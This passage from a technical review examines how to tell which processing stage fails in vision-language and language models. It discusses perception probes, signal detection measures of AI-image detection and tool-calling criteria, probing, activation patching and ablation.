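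Sternberg notes that the multiplicative version requires the contributions of the two stages to be uncorrelated, because only then does the average of a product equal the product of the averages. The reaction-time version does not need this assumption. Benchmarks can easily violate it, for instance if cluttered diagrams tend to come with harder problems. In the extreme case, where the worse stage fails on every question that the better stage fails on, accuracy equals the lower of the two success rates. Accuracy on clear pictures is then 0.8 for easier problems and 0.5 for harder ones, and on blurred pictures it is 0.6 and 0.5. Blurring now reduces accuracy by a quarter on easier problems and not at all on harder ones, even though each manipulation still affects only one stage.

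Guessing also distorts the ratios. On yes-or-no questions where every failure leads to a coin flip, 0.72 becomes 0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86, and the other cells rise to 0.74, 0.725 and 0.65. The ratios are now 0.86 and 0.90. If $g$ is the chance of guessing correctly, the correction

$$p\,r = \frac{P(\text{correct}) - g}{1 - g}$$

recovers the original table. But it assumes that a failure leaves the model with a blind guess. When a picture of a five-legged animal prompts the answer "four", the model does worse than guessing.

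Henson's objection also applies here. A single process would produce the same four numbers if accuracy were proportional to the strength of one signal, and if blurring weakened that signal by a third and harder problems weakened it by three eighths. Sternberg's answer to this kind of problem is that a tidy pattern supports separate modules only if a plausible mechanism would generate it. Two steps that must both succeed are a plausible mechanism, so the equal ratios are decent evidence for separate modules, provided that each manipulation leaves the other step unaffected.

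Manipulations like that are hard to find. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) varied how they presented problems to five open text models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Shuffling the sentences of a maths problem together with those of irrelevant problems cut average accuracy from 89.5% to 55.1%. The prompt still contained everything the model needed, so the difficulty of the underlying problem can't explain the drop. But shuffling also adds reasoning, because the model has to work out which sentences belong together and in what order, so it would be a stretch to call the drop a failure to take in the input.

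### See, Think, Use

Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, diagnose one question at a time. They say a model must see the relevant evidence, think about it correctly and use it in its answer, and they test this by asking the same model extra questions. They studied two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, on six datasets. The hardest dataset for both models is VLMs-are-Biased, from which the researchers took counting questions about edited pictures, such as one of an animal with an extra leg.

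In their box-drawing probe, Ding and colleagues ask the model to draw a separate box around every instance of the object in question, such as every leg. On counting questions, the model passes if it draws as many boxes as there are legs, even if some are misplaced. They prefer this to asking for a number because a model can recall how many legs a pig has, while each box has to mark a place in the picture. On questions about whether an object is present, the overlap between the model's box and the true box must be at least half of the total area they cover. If the object is absent, the model must draw no box.

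In the text-replacement probe, the model is given the original question again with text in place of the picture. For the edited pictures, the text is a sentence that names the object, mentions the edit and states the count. For MathVerse, a set of geometry problems, it is the text-only version of the problem. If the model still answers wrongly, the fault presumably isn't in its perception.

Each question has one of five outcomes, depending on the model's ordinary answer and the probe results. The last two columns give the percentage of questions with each outcome for Qwen on VLMs-are-Biased and for InternVL on V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large pictures.

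| Outcome | Boxes | Answer from text | Answer from picture | Qwen, VLMs-are-Biased | InternVL, V\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | right | either | right | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Right without seeing | wrong | either | right | 2.1 | 52.4 |
| See error | wrong | either | wrong | 69.3 | 47.1 |
| Think error | right | wrong | wrong | 0.0 | not tested |
| Seen, not used | right | right | wrong | 26.5 | 0.0 |

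Qwen answered only 4.2% of the questions about edited pictures correctly. It drew the right number of boxes on 28.6% of them and answered 100% correctly from the text. Ding and colleagues conclude that on this dataset Qwen fails to use what it sees. But by their own classification, errors in seeing are more than twice as common as cases where Qwen saw the evidence and didn't use it, so both faults may be present. Even where Qwen drew the right number of boxes, it answered only about 7% of the questions correctly, so better perception alone would probably not have fixed the failure.

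The five outcomes depend on knowing the right answers. Ding and colleagues also propose a measure of use that doesn't, based on counterfactual image pairs. The model gets the same question about an edited picture $v$ and its original $v'$. If $C$ is its answer and $A$ is its set of boxes, then

$$\text{USE} = \Pr\big[\,C(v,q) \neq C(v',q)\ \big|\ A(v,q) \not\sim A(v',q)\,\big],$$

where $\not\sim$ means that the boxes differ in the relevant way. For counting, the number of boxes must differ. In words, USE is how often the answer changes among the pairs where the boxes change. The question is identical on both sides, so whatever its wording suggests about the answer cannot account for a difference.

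On BEAF, which pairs photographs with copies that lack one object, USE was 92.2% for Qwen and 78.0% for InternVL. On VLMs-are-Biased, it fell to 10.9% and 24.6%. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached only 19.6% on the same test, so the problem isn't confined to the 8-billion-parameter models. When Ding and colleagues kept only the pairs with correct boxes on both sides, Qwen's figure fell to 6.3%, which suggests that the low scores weren't caused by erratic boxes changing while the model's perception stayed the same. The measure is also generous, since it counts any change of answer, including a change to another wrong number.

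A simpler test would be to replace the picture with a plain grey one and see if the answer changes. This changed 94.6% of Qwen's answers on VLMs-are-Biased, so the model does rely heavily on the picture. But the picture of the animal apparently also prompts Qwen to give the familiar count, which it did on 75.9% of the edited items with the picture and 16.6% without it. Removing the picture therefore removes the cause of the error along with the evidence. Changing one fact in the picture avoids this problem.

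### Boxes and descriptions as reports of perception

Bounding boxes are a self-report given as coordinates, and the model produces them in a separate run. They show what the model can extract from a picture when asked for locations, but it may have extracted less in the run where it answered "four".

If the picture comes before the question in the prompt, the activations at the image tokens are identical in both runs, because tokens can't attend to later positions. Correct boxes are therefore good evidence that those activations contained enough information to locate the legs. The boxes don't show whether that information never reached the position that produced the answer, or reached it but was overridden by the familiar count. "Seen, not used" covers both cases, and distinguishing them requires internal evidence, such as results from activation patching.

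Neither probe tests whether the model can count the legs it sees. To answer directly, it has to count them before it writes anything. In the box-drawing run it can deal with one leg at a time, and the researchers do the counting. The replacement text gives the number, so Qwen's score of 100% shows only that it can repeat a count from a sentence. A model that located five legs but couldn't count them at a glance would also be classed as "seen, not used". Failure to count is probably not the main explanation, because writing out its reasoning should let the model count step by step, yet this raised Qwen's USE only from 10.9% to 13.6%. The frequency of the familiar count also points to stored knowledge, although miscounting by one could sometimes produce the same number.

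The opposite error, in which the probe fails although the model perceives what it needs to answer the question, is easier to demonstrate. On V\*, InternVL's boxes were right for only one of 191 questions (0.5%), yet it answered 52.9% correctly with the picture and 35.1% without it. Nearly 18 percentage points of its accuracy therefore came from the picture, and the boxes barely reflect this. "Right without seeing" is the wrong label for many of these answers. InternVL may have trouble expressing a small object's location in coordinates, or it may perceive the object's colour well enough but locate the object too loosely to pass the overlap test.

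This also undermines the formula that Ding and colleagues propose for predicting accuracy from the three stages:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \min(\text{SEE}, \text{THINK}) \times \text{USE}.$$

The prediction is fairly close for Qwen on VLMs-are-Biased, where 0.286 × 0.109 gives 3.1% and the model scored 4.2%. For InternVL on V\*, the prediction can't exceed 0.5% whatever the value of USE, but the model scored 52.9%. Taking the minimum also assumes the extreme case in which both stages fail on the same questions. If the stages were independent, the formula should use a product instead.

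In some BEAF cases, the box is wrong but the answer is right. After an object was removed, the models sometimes drew a box where it used to be. With the larger image budget that Ding and colleagues tested, Qwen still answered 46.7% of these questions correctly, saying the object was absent even though it drew a box for it in the other run. The figure for InternVL was 8.4%.

A model's own descriptions can also leave out information it uses. In a variant of the text-replacement probe, the model describes the picture itself and later answers from that description. For maths problems, it is told to include every number and label in the figure and not to solve the problem. When Qwen reasoned at length on MathVerse, it got 75.9% right from the human-written text and 60.3% from its own descriptions. It got 72.5% from the picture itself, so it must have been using information that its descriptions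 left out, and the gap between the two text conditions can't simply be blamed on perception. The same was true of InternVL on MathVerse, and of both models on DynaMath, another set of maths problems.

Even the human-written text is an imperfect substitute for perfect perception. When Qwen had to answer MathVerse questions directly, it scored slightly lower from the text (49.5%) than from the picture (54.1%). If the text had only removed the difficulty of seeing, Qwen should have scored at least as high with it.

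These results suggest that a correct box or description is fairly good evidence that the information was available to the model, but a wrong one is poor evidence that it wasn't.

### Whether the matching remedy helps

A diagnosis gains support if a remedy aimed at the diagnosed stage works and another remedy doesn't. This evidence requires only that the boxes predict which questions improve, not that they accurately describe what the model perceived.

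Ding and colleagues had two such remedies. One raised the number of visual tokens from at most 256 to between 1,024 and 2,560 for Qwen, with a comparable increase for InternVL. The other replaced the direct answer with written reasoning, repeated five times with a vote on the result. They tested all four combinations, which is the design that Sternberg's method calls for. From their accuracies one can work out how much the extra tokens multiplied accuracy with and without written reasoning:

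| | Direct, few tokens | Direct, more tokens | Reasoning, few tokens | Reasoning, more tokens | Ratio, direct | Ratio, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*, Qwen | 59.2 | 82.7 | 58.1 | 82.7 | 1.40 | 1.42 |
| V\*, InternVL | 52.9 | 69.6 | 48.7 | 51.8 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| MathVerse, Qwen | 54.1 | 56.2 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| MathVerse, InternVL | 58.0 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 60.6 | 1.06 | 0.91 |

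Qwen's ratios are nearly equal, as the multiplicative model predicts. But this is a weak test, because on each dataset one of the two remedies did very little, leaving little room for an interaction. InternVL's ratios are clearly unequal. On MathVerse, more visual tokens helped it when it answered directly but hurt it when it wrote out its reasoning, and no correction for guessing can turn a loss into a gain. So for InternVL, at least one remedy must affect more than its intended stage. Some of the loss might also come from the length limit, since a question counted as wrong if all five attempts reached it.

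The averages show that different datasets need different remedies. More visual tokens raised Qwen's accuracy on V\* by 23.5 points, while written reasoning changed it by about one point. On MathVerse, the same two remedies added 2.1 and 18.4 points. But anyone could guess without a probe that more pixels would help with small objects and more reasoning with geometry. The diagnosis is useful only if it identifies which questions within a dataset need each remedy.

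On MathVerse, the text-replacement probe apparently picked out the questions where reasoning was the obstacle. Qwen failed 220 questions when it answered directly from the text. On those questions, written reasoning raised its accuracy from the picture from 32.3% to 68.2%, while extra visual tokens raised it only to 34.1%. The published figures imply that on the other 216 questions, written reasoning raised accuracy only from 76.4% to 76.9%, even though about 50 of those answers had been wrong and could have improved. InternVL showed the same pattern less sharply, with gains of 15.0 and 3.6 points.

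V\* provides much weaker evidence for the boxes. Extra visual tokens raised Qwen's accuracy from 49.0% to 77.6% on the 143 questions where its boxes had been wrong. On the 48 questions with correct boxes, they raised the number of right answers from 43 to 47. The extra tokens therefore removed most of the errors in both groups, and the first group gained more mainly because it had more errors to begin with. However, the second group's five errors are too few for a firm conclusion. InternVL's results don't allow the same comparison because the probe flagged 190 of the 191 questions. More pixels also helped InternVL, which confirms that the dataset needs more pixels but doesn't support the boxes.

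Ding and colleagues also tested the diagnosis by assigning the same mix of remedies to questions at random. For Qwen on MathVerse, following the diagnosis gave 72.0%, compared with 63.7% for random assignment. Qwen's difference on V\* was smaller (80.6% versus 76.8%), and InternVL showed no difference there. These comparisons used the answer key to decide which probes had failed, so they measure how informative the diagnosis is, not what a developer could achieve in practice.

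A successful remedy can still mislead about which stage failed if it works by changing a different stage. Written reasoning, for example, can change how a model treats the picture as well as how it reasons. On the BEAF questions where Qwen's boxes had been wrong, written reasoning lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.9%. In many of the reasoning chains, Qwen described the removed object as present and justified this from the rest of the scene, in one case inferring a horse from a mounted police officer.

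The remedy for failures of use has a bigger problem, because the model can get the answer from it without looking at the picture again. Ding and colleagues put the model's own boxes into the prompt before the question, which raised Qwen's USE on VLMs-are-Biased from 10.9 to 60.9%. With more visual tokens, it also raised accuracy on the edited pictures from 8.1 to 29.8%. They treat this as a repair of the link between perception and answer, but the model could simply count five boxes listed in the prompt. The results on BEAF suggest that something like this happens. Where Qwen had drawn a box for an object that was no longer there, putting that box into the prompt reduced its accuracy from 46.7% to zero. So the remedy shows that boxes in the prompt can outweigh both stored knowledge and the picture, but not that the model had ignored something it perceived when it first answered.

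Current frontier models raise the same difficulties on a larger scale. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on questions that people can answer from a picture or video without special knowledge, such as whether a car would fit into a gap. People got 93.1% right and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring what the picture doesn't show, and 5% to reasoning. These shares depend a good deal on how the categories are defined. Guo and colleagues counted missing a decisive visual cue, which accounts for 21% of the errors, as a failure of inference. Counting it as perception would make the first two shares about 74% and 20%.

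They also let some of the models inspect the pictures again with software tools, which cut the number of failures from 944 to 759. Missed cues fell from 154 to 110 and misjudged sizes from 137 to 105, which fits the idea that the models' first inspection wasn't careful enough. But the tools came with extra reasoning, in some set-ups more than 42,000 tokens per question, so this isn't a clean test of that idea. More reasoning doesn't reliably help by itself, however. One increase in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort lowered its accuracy by 14 points on questions about what had happened before the scene.

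A second look barely reduced one kind of perceptual error. Cases where a model mistook the overlap of two things in the image for alignment in space fell from 102 to 101. Guo and colleagues explain that zooming into a flat picture can't recover the depth it lacks. But people judge depth from the same pictures, so the cues must be there, and the models seem to have trouble interpreting them.

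## Telling what a model discriminates from how it tends to answer

Most of the evidence so far consists of counts of right answers. When a question has only two possible answers, such a count depends on how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart and how strongly it favours one answer. A model that calls every portrait AI-generated gets all the AI-generated ones right without using anything in the pictures. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates these two quantities using only the answers.

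### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose that each portrait produces some amount of evidence that it is AI-generated, and that the model answers "AI" when this amount exceeds a threshold $k$. The evidence varies from picture to picture. For real photographs it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and for AI images one with mean $\mu$ and the same standard deviation. The hit rate $H$ is the share of AI images that the model calls "AI", and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of real photographs that it calls "AI". If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution,

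$$H = \Phi(\mu - k), \qquad F = \Phi(-k).$$

Let $z$ be the inverse of $\Phi$. Then $z(H) = \mu - k$ and $z(F) = -k$, which gives

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) = \mu, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big] = k - \tfrac{\mu}{2}.$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, $c$, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them, and a negative value means the model is biased towards answering "AI".

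Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 models to judge 198 portraits. A third were photographs, and the rest were recreations of them by two image generators. Anthropic's claude-opus-4.8 called 96.2% of the AI images "AI", but also 68.2% of the photographs:

$$d' = 1.776 - 0.473 = 1.30, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.776 + 0.473) = -1.12.$$

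The published criterion is −1.10. The small difference comes from a correction that adds half a case to each count, which changes 127 hits out of 132 to 127.5 out of 133, and 45 false alarms out of 66 to 45.5 out of 67. The corrected values, $d'$ = 1.27 and $c$ = −1.10, match the paper's.

The table applies the same calculation to three other models. Its last column gives $\Phi(d'/2)$, the accuracy a model with this sensitivity would reach if it had no bias toward either answer.

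| Model | AI images called "AI" | Photographs called "AI" | $d'$ | $c$ | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy at $c = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 1.27 | −1.10 | 64.0% | 74% |
| llama-4-maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 1.11 | +1.45 | 58.3% | 71% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 3.13 | +0.44 | 92.8% | 94% |
| claude-fable-5 | 100% | 22.7% | 3.41 | −0.97 | 88.6% | 96% |

Claude-opus-4.8 and llama-4-maverick make nearly opposite errors, but they are about equally bad at telling the two kinds of portrait apart. Adults in their twenties had a $d'$ of 2.33 and a criterion near zero, and got 88.5% right. Claude-fable-5 had higher sensitivity but scored no better, because it called so many photographs "AI". A neutral criterion would raise claude-opus-4.8's score by about ten points, but it would still score well below the young adults.

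These criteria depend on the prompt as well as the model. Kim and colleagues first showed every model four labelled portraits. When they repeated the test with other examples, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once over six passes, partly because some models' answers vary even when the prompt stays the same.

### Perfect scores and unequal spreads

Claude-fable-5 correctly identified all 132 AI images, and $z(1)$ is infinite, so its $d'$ depends on how one handles the perfect score. Without the half-case correction, Kim and colleagues got a $d'$ of 5.50 and a $c$ of −2.00, which they rightly call artefacts. But the corrected values also depend on the number of images. A single miss would have lowered $d'$ from 3.41 to 3.02. A perfect score on ten times as many AI images would have raised $d'$ to about 4.1 and moved $c$ to about −1.3, with no change in the model.

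The published 95% interval for this $d'$, 3.10 to 3.75, probably understates the uncertainty. Kim and colleagues computed it by resampling the portraits. The original data contain no misses, so no resample can contain one, and the interval reflects only the variation in false alarms.

The equal standard deviations in the model above are also an assumption. Maniscalco and Lau, in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, cover the version of the theory that drops it. If the evidence from AI images has standard deviation $s$, then $z(H) = (\mu - k)/s$ and

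$$z(H) - z(F) = \frac{\mu}{s} + k\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right),$$

so the measured $d'$ now depends on the threshold. With $\mu = 2$ and $s = 1.5$, it is 1.33 at $k = 0$ and 2.00 at $k = 2$. A model could seem to become more sensitive merely by becoming more cautious.

This may well matter for the portraits, because the AI images came from two generators and one generator's images were easier to detect (gpt-5.6-sol detected 80.3% of one set and 93.9% of the other). Mixing easier and harder images tends to widen the spread. Graded answers can reveal such a problem where a single pair of rates can't, because they show how $H$ and $F$ change together as the threshold moves.

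### Why a criterion shift does not identify a response stage

Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) argue in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that a perceptual effect can change measured bias, $c$, so a change in $c$ alone need not come from the decision. They reject the view that $d'$ measures perception and $c$ measures what happens afterwards, which implies that a truly perceptual effect must show up in $d'$.

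The formulas make this easy to see. Suppose that something in the image encoder makes every face look a little smoother than it is, and that this adds $\delta$ to the evidence for "AI" from every portrait. Then

$$d' = (\mu + \delta - k) - (\delta - k) = \mu, \qquad c = (k - \delta) - \tfrac{\mu}{2}.$$

Sensitivity stays the same and the criterion falls by $\delta$, exactly as if the model had lowered its threshold by that amount. So claude-opus-4.8's criterion of −1.10 is compatible with a low threshold, with photographs that look artificial to it, and with a mixture of the two. (*Demos and Code*, a page from Witt's laboratory, lists a 2016 erratum to the paper, but this point follows from the formulas alone.)

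Asking a model for its reasons doesn't settle whether it can tell AI images from photographs or just tends to answer "AI". Kim and colleagues collected a one-sentence reason with each answer. Across all the models, reasons that mentioned over-smooth skin went with accuracy 24.4 points above average on AI images and 77.6 points below average on photographs. One would expect this if models mention smoothness when they answer "AI". The cue did carry some information, since "AI" answers that cited it were right 12.2 points more often than those that didn't. But a model could say that the skin in a photograph is too smooth either because it looked that way to the model or because the model has a low threshold for answering "AI".

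A perceptual fault can also change both measures. If $\mu$ falls from 2 to 1 while the threshold stays at 1, $d'$ drops by 1 and $c$ rises from 0 to 0.5. The model appears biased against answering "AI", although only the evidence has weakened.

In the other direction, a fault late in the process can lower $d'$. *Decision noise*, a paper from 2008, answered criticisms of signal detection theory by supposing that people can't hold their threshold steady. If the threshold varies from trial to trial with standard deviation $\sigma$,

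$$d' = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}},$$

so with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$ the measured value is 1.41, even though the evidence is as good as before. A network run without random sampling has no such jitter. But a late layer that mixes something irrelevant into the evidence, such as the length of a text, has much the same effect across a set of items.

### Decisions to act

The same calculation works for a model's choice between acting and holding back. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, describe two open models with almost equal balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) on a test of when to call a software tool. One rarely calls the tool even when it should, and the other calls it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't. Their balanced accuracies don't show that the first needs to call the tool more often and the second less often.

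An ordinary benchmark gives a criterion relative to its own mix of examples, so criteria from two benchmarks aren't comparable. Dong and colleagues therefore built 1,880 questions for which a rule computes the strength of the case for acting. Each question describes a physical state at a distance $v$ from normal and a tool that would change it by $m$. The score is how much closer to normal the tool brings things:

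$$\Delta U = |v| - |v + m|.$$

A humidifier in a very dry room scores $2 - 0 = +2$, and the right answer is "Yes". An industrial dehumidifier in the same room scores $2 - 5 = -3$. In a dangerously wet room the two answers swap, so a model that knows what the tools do must still take in the state of the room. They then fit a curve to how often a model says "Yes",

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\Delta U - \tau)}},$$

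where the slope $a$ plays the part of sensitivity and $\tau$, the score at which the curve crosses one half, plays the part of the criterion.

Across the 44 open models fitted, sensitivity mostly rose with model size within a family. Of the 21 models without extended reasoning whose criterion could be estimated from the data, 18 were conservative, meaning they answered "Yes" less often than the rule warranted. The curve describes the models' behaviour only roughly, because their answers depended on whether the score was negative and hardly at all on its magnitude. Nine of the 21 also never reached a "Yes" rate of one half, so their $\tau$ is an extrapolation.

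A reluctance to act and a reluctance to say "Yes" look the same on these questions. To separate them, Dong and colleagues reversed the wording, for example asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. If $\tau_d$ is a threshold on the evidence and $b$ is a preference for the word "No", the measured threshold is $\tau_d + b$ with the original wording and $\tau_d - b$ with the reversed wording. Half the difference between the two is $b$. For four of the 16 models tested, $b$ was 3 to 4 units and $\tau_d$ was close to neutral. The other 12 stayed conservative after the correction.

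Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion directly. They added a fixed vector to the residual stream about 60% of the way up the network, and separately trained four models to imitate copies of themselves with such a vector added. After this training, one 8-billion-parameter model's $\tau$ went from +2.33 to −2.11, while its slope changed only from 0.47 to 0.55. No model's sensitivity changed significantly, though for two of the four the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest change. Most of the shift changed direction with the reversed wordings, so on these questions the training had mainly taught the models to prefer "Yes". On two tests without a yes-or-no answer, a shift towards acting still appeared, and in the two models examined it was larger than the shift produced by training a preference for "Yes".

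This is decent evidence that one can change the criterion without changing sensitivity much, but it doesn't show that the criterion belongs to a response stage. Adding the same vector on every question is very close to adding $\delta$ to every item's evidence, and we can't tell from the formulas whether the result is a lower threshold or stronger evidence for acting.

### Comparing activations with answers

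Measuring a network's activations as well as its answers can help separate what it discriminates from how it tends to answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied the same measure to both. He asked six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and compared each base model, trained only to predict text, with the version its developers had trained further to work as an assistant (post-training). The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 summaries of textbook chapters.

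For the answers, he took the difference between the log-probabilities of "AI" and "human" for each text. This gives a graded score, from which he computed

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC}),$$

where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. No threshold enters the formula. For the activations, he trained probes at the position that produces the answer, two thirds of the way up the network, and tested them on texts they hadn't been trained on.

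He also checked whether sensitivity and criterion vary independently, as the theory requires, by adding a sentence to the prompt that gave the share of AI texts as 20% or 80%. The higher share moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text under either prompt, so the criterion could not shift. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where answers varied freely, the criterion shifted reliably every time and sensitivity did so three times. The two measures are therefore approximately independent, but a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in $d'$ between two prompts is only weak evidence that sensitivity differs.

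The size of the response was odder. An ideal judge who believed the sentence would shift the log-odds of every text by

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \ln 16 \approx 2.77.$$

The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, almost uniformly across texts. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, and by quite different amounts for different texts, which a change of threshold alone wouldn't produce. Part of the difference between base and post-trained models arises because post-trained models give more extreme log-odds in general.

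In the main comparison, the probes distinguished AI texts from human texts much better than the models' answers did. The median probe reached a $d'$ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. Many of the $d'$ values for the models' answers were near zero, and some were clearly negative, such as −1.01 for the post-trained Qwen3 8B on the newspaper segments. A negative $d'$ means that human texts got higher scores for "AI" than AI texts did. The choice of threshold can't cause this, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the texts.

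Post-training reduced sensitivity by an average of 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), with falls in 14 of 18 comparisons. With two other versions of the prompt included, the average reduction was 0.29, but sensitivity fell under every version in only eight of the 18 comparisons.

A negative $d'$ still doesn't identify the faulty stage. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 vision-language models by asking whether two photographs showed the same animal. In the hardest condition, where different animals looked alike and photographs of the same animal looked different, 17 models scored below chance. On balanced pairs, this means that $F$ exceeded $H$ and $d'$ was negative. A model that compares overall appearance instead of stripes or spots would get this result even if it correctly turned its comparison into an answer.

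Something similar may explain some of Laubrock's negative values. Probes he trained on the newspaper segments also ranked the chats the wrong way round, so features that mark AI texts in one collection can mark human texts in the other. He tested this by training one base model on about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Its $d'$ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chats. Its answers on individual chats followed the scores of a probe for news authorship (a rank correlation of 0.68), so the model had learned a rule that was valid for news and applied it to the chats, where it was wrong.

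### What the second measurement has to add

Much of what the probes found was present in the words themselves, so the gap between probe and answer doesn't by itself show that the models identified who wrote the texts. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 1.73 on the chats, more than the median probe, and a probe on the input embeddings, before any layer had run, reached 1.48. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on labelled texts of the same kind, while the models answered without any. When Laubrock put 16 labelled examples in the prompt, sensitivity on the chats rose reliably in 8 of 11 cases, although post-trained models still had lower sensitivity than their base models.

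His second task gives the probes a fairer test. He asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but OLMo 2's answers had a $d'$ of only 0.80, and Apertus's had a $d'$ of −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model is trained to imitate example answers, raised these values to 3.36 and 4.54 (the highest the data allowed), while the probes stayed perfect.

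This looks like a fault in the readout, since the truth was available at the position that produces the answer. But the network may not use information that a probe can read, so Laubrock also patched activations from the fine-tuned version of each model into its base version. In Apertus, activations from the positions after the statement transferred 96% of the improvement at layer 10, while activations from the statement never transferred more than 23%. In OLMo 2, activations from the statement transferred 82% at layer 12, even though all later layers were still the base model's.

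The base version of OLMo 2 could therefore use the statement well once the statement's activations had changed, which suggests that a large part of the fault was in how the model encoded negation. In Apertus, most of the improvement came at the positions that carry information from the statement to the answer. In both base models the probes were perfectly accurate but the answers were poor, so those two measurements alone would have led to the same diagnosis for each.

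## Removing parts of a network

Laubrock's probes were equally accurate on two models whose answers were poor for different reasons, so reading a network's activations does not always show which stage is faulty. Ablation is a more direct test, because the researcher removes a component and sees which tasks the network then performs worse. It is the closest equivalent of the lesions that neuropsychologists study, and it has some of the same problems.

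### What goes in the gap

Later layers of a transformer always receive some value from every component, so a researcher who removes a component has to choose a replacement for its output, and the choice affects what a deficit means. If $a(x)$ is the component's output on input $x$, zero ablation replaces it with 0, mean ablation replaces it with the average of $a$ over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with $a(x')$, where $x'$ is another input.

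In a hypothetical network, one component outputs 11 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9 when it is singular. A later layer outputs "are" if the number is above 10, "is" if it is below 10, and either word at random if it is exactly 10. The intact network always outputs the correct verb.

| Replacement | Plural subjects right | Singular subjects right |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 100% |
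| Mean (10) | 50% | 50% |
| Value from a random sentence | 50% | 50% |
| Value from a sentence with the opposite number | 0% | 0% |

Under zero ablation, the network outputs "is" every time. A researcher would see it fail on plurals and succeed on singulars, and might conclude that the component handles only plurals, although it handles both. This happens because the component supplies a constant 10 along with the information, and zero ablation removes both. If another layer relied on that constant for an unrelated task, that task would fail too. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that activations are seldom zero. Setting them to zero can push a network into states unlike any it normally enters, and then a drop in performance doesn't show that the component mattered.

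Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation between inputs. It does less harm, but the average can be a value that never occurs, like the 10 here. Resample ablation uses values that the component does produce, but the result depends on the other input. A value from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number gives the later layer false information, so accuracy falls below chance, while a value from a sentence with the same number changes nothing, however much the network depends on the component. If a researcher resamples many components at once, the combination may also be one that no single input would produce.

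Even a well-chosen ablation shows only that a component is necessary. Suppose two attention heads both carry whether the subject is singular or plural, and a later layer can use either. Removing one head has no effect, although each is sufficient. If the later layer needs both, removing either one ruins the answer, although neither is sufficient. Hanna and colleagues therefore look for circuits, which are small parts of the network, generally no more than 5% of it, that still perform the task when the researcher ablates everything else, and whose removal destroys performance.

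### Lesions in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the human brain. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and ranked its units by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences. A unit is one coordinate of the residual stream after a given layer, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of them.

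Removing the top 0.125% of units (about 164 in that model) lowered scores on three language benchmarks across ten models, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations. Removing the same number of random units had an effect size of 0.1. With 1% of the language units removed, one model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". After random damage, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

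The random control shows that the effect depends on which 164 units are removed. It doesn't show that these units serve language in particular, because a model reduced to gibberish would presumably fail at arithmetic too. Showing that would require some other ability to survive their removal. The same procedure found units for reasoning in only three models and for social inference in only four, so on this evidence language networks look more common than networks for reasoning or social inference.

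Other studies of grammar report similar gaps between selected and random units:

- *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that removing the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon cost seven models 7.61% on average, against 1.68% for random units. Phenomena whose units responded more consistently did not show larger effects, so a unit's selectivity seems a poor guide to how much the network needs it.
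- *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) disabled 5,228 of a model's 458,752 neurons. The predicted next word changed its part of speech 41.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for equally many random neurons in each layer. This counts changes, though, and a noun in place of a verb may be a perfectly good continuation.

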